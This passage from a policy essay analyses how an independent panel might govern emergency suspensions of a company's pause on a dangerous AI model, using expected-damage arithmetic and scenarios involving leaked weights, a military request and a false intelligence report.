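The panel doesn't need exceptional judgement to improve on the alternatives. In the first section's invented example, pausing in an emergency cost a company 30 and spared the public a harm of either 5 or 50. Overriding the pause saves 25 if the harm is 5 and does net damage of 20 if it is 50. If the two are equally likely, a company that always overrides does avoidable damage of 10 on average, and a company that can never override does 12.5. A panel that judged wrongly in 20% of cases would do avoidable damage of 4.5 on average. The panel would do better than a company that always overrides as long as it was right more than about 56% of the time.

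In one scenario, a competitor recklessly publishes the weights of a model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws and has no effective filters. The company wants to give its own paused model to banks, power companies and software maintainers so that they can repair the flaws first. The panel approves the request by five votes to two. The first rule would bar a request to release the model to everyone because customers were leaving.

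The panel renews the suspension on day 30 with the same five votes, but renewal on day 60 requires six, so the suspension ends. The rival's weights are still circulating, and the defenders lose a tool they still need. The clause is designed for temporary threats, but the release of the weights is permanent. Even if the company had announced an amendment on the first day, the six months' notice would have left the defenders without the model for about four months. Shortening the notice would fix this case but make it easier to abandon the pause in others.

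In wartime, the military might ask for the paused model and want the weapons filters removed. The chief executive could truthfully say that the panel decides on the model and that nobody can remove the filters. The panel could also check whether the request is urgent, and months of earlier negotiation would suggest that it is not. If the government issued a binding order, the company would almost certainly obey, because a private rule cannot override the law. The panel could then do little except publish its objections, if secrecy rules allowed it to.

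To judge secret evidence, the panel would also need security clearances, which the government can revoke. If the panel approved the request, the 30-day limit could create the danger the Pentagon feared with Anthropic, since a failed vote would force the company to withdraw a model that soldiers were using. An exemption for copies already delivered would avoid that, but the military would then keep the model for the rest of the war without another vote.

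Suppose a false intelligence report says that a foreign laboratory is weeks from a model that could disable power grids. The panel votes four to three to suspend the pause so that the company can resume training and build defences. On day 9 the panel learns that the report is wrong, and it can end the suspension the next day. Renewal takes five votes, so even if the members are too embarrassed to end the suspension early, it lapses on day 30 unless one of the three opponents changes sides. The partly trained model goes back under the pause, but the company's researchers keep whatever they learned during the suspension. The public can see who voted for the suspension and why, which may make the panel more careful next time, perhaps too careful if the next report is true.

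In all three situations the company chose the panel, and it could fill the seats with people who owe it their careers. That risk would be lower if the evaluators nominated some members and a court or state official nominated others. The company could also delete the whole promise after six months' notice, and California's law could not prevent that. A contract like OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general could prevent it if the contract required the state's consent to any change. However, companies rarely sign such contracts unless a regulator has something they want.
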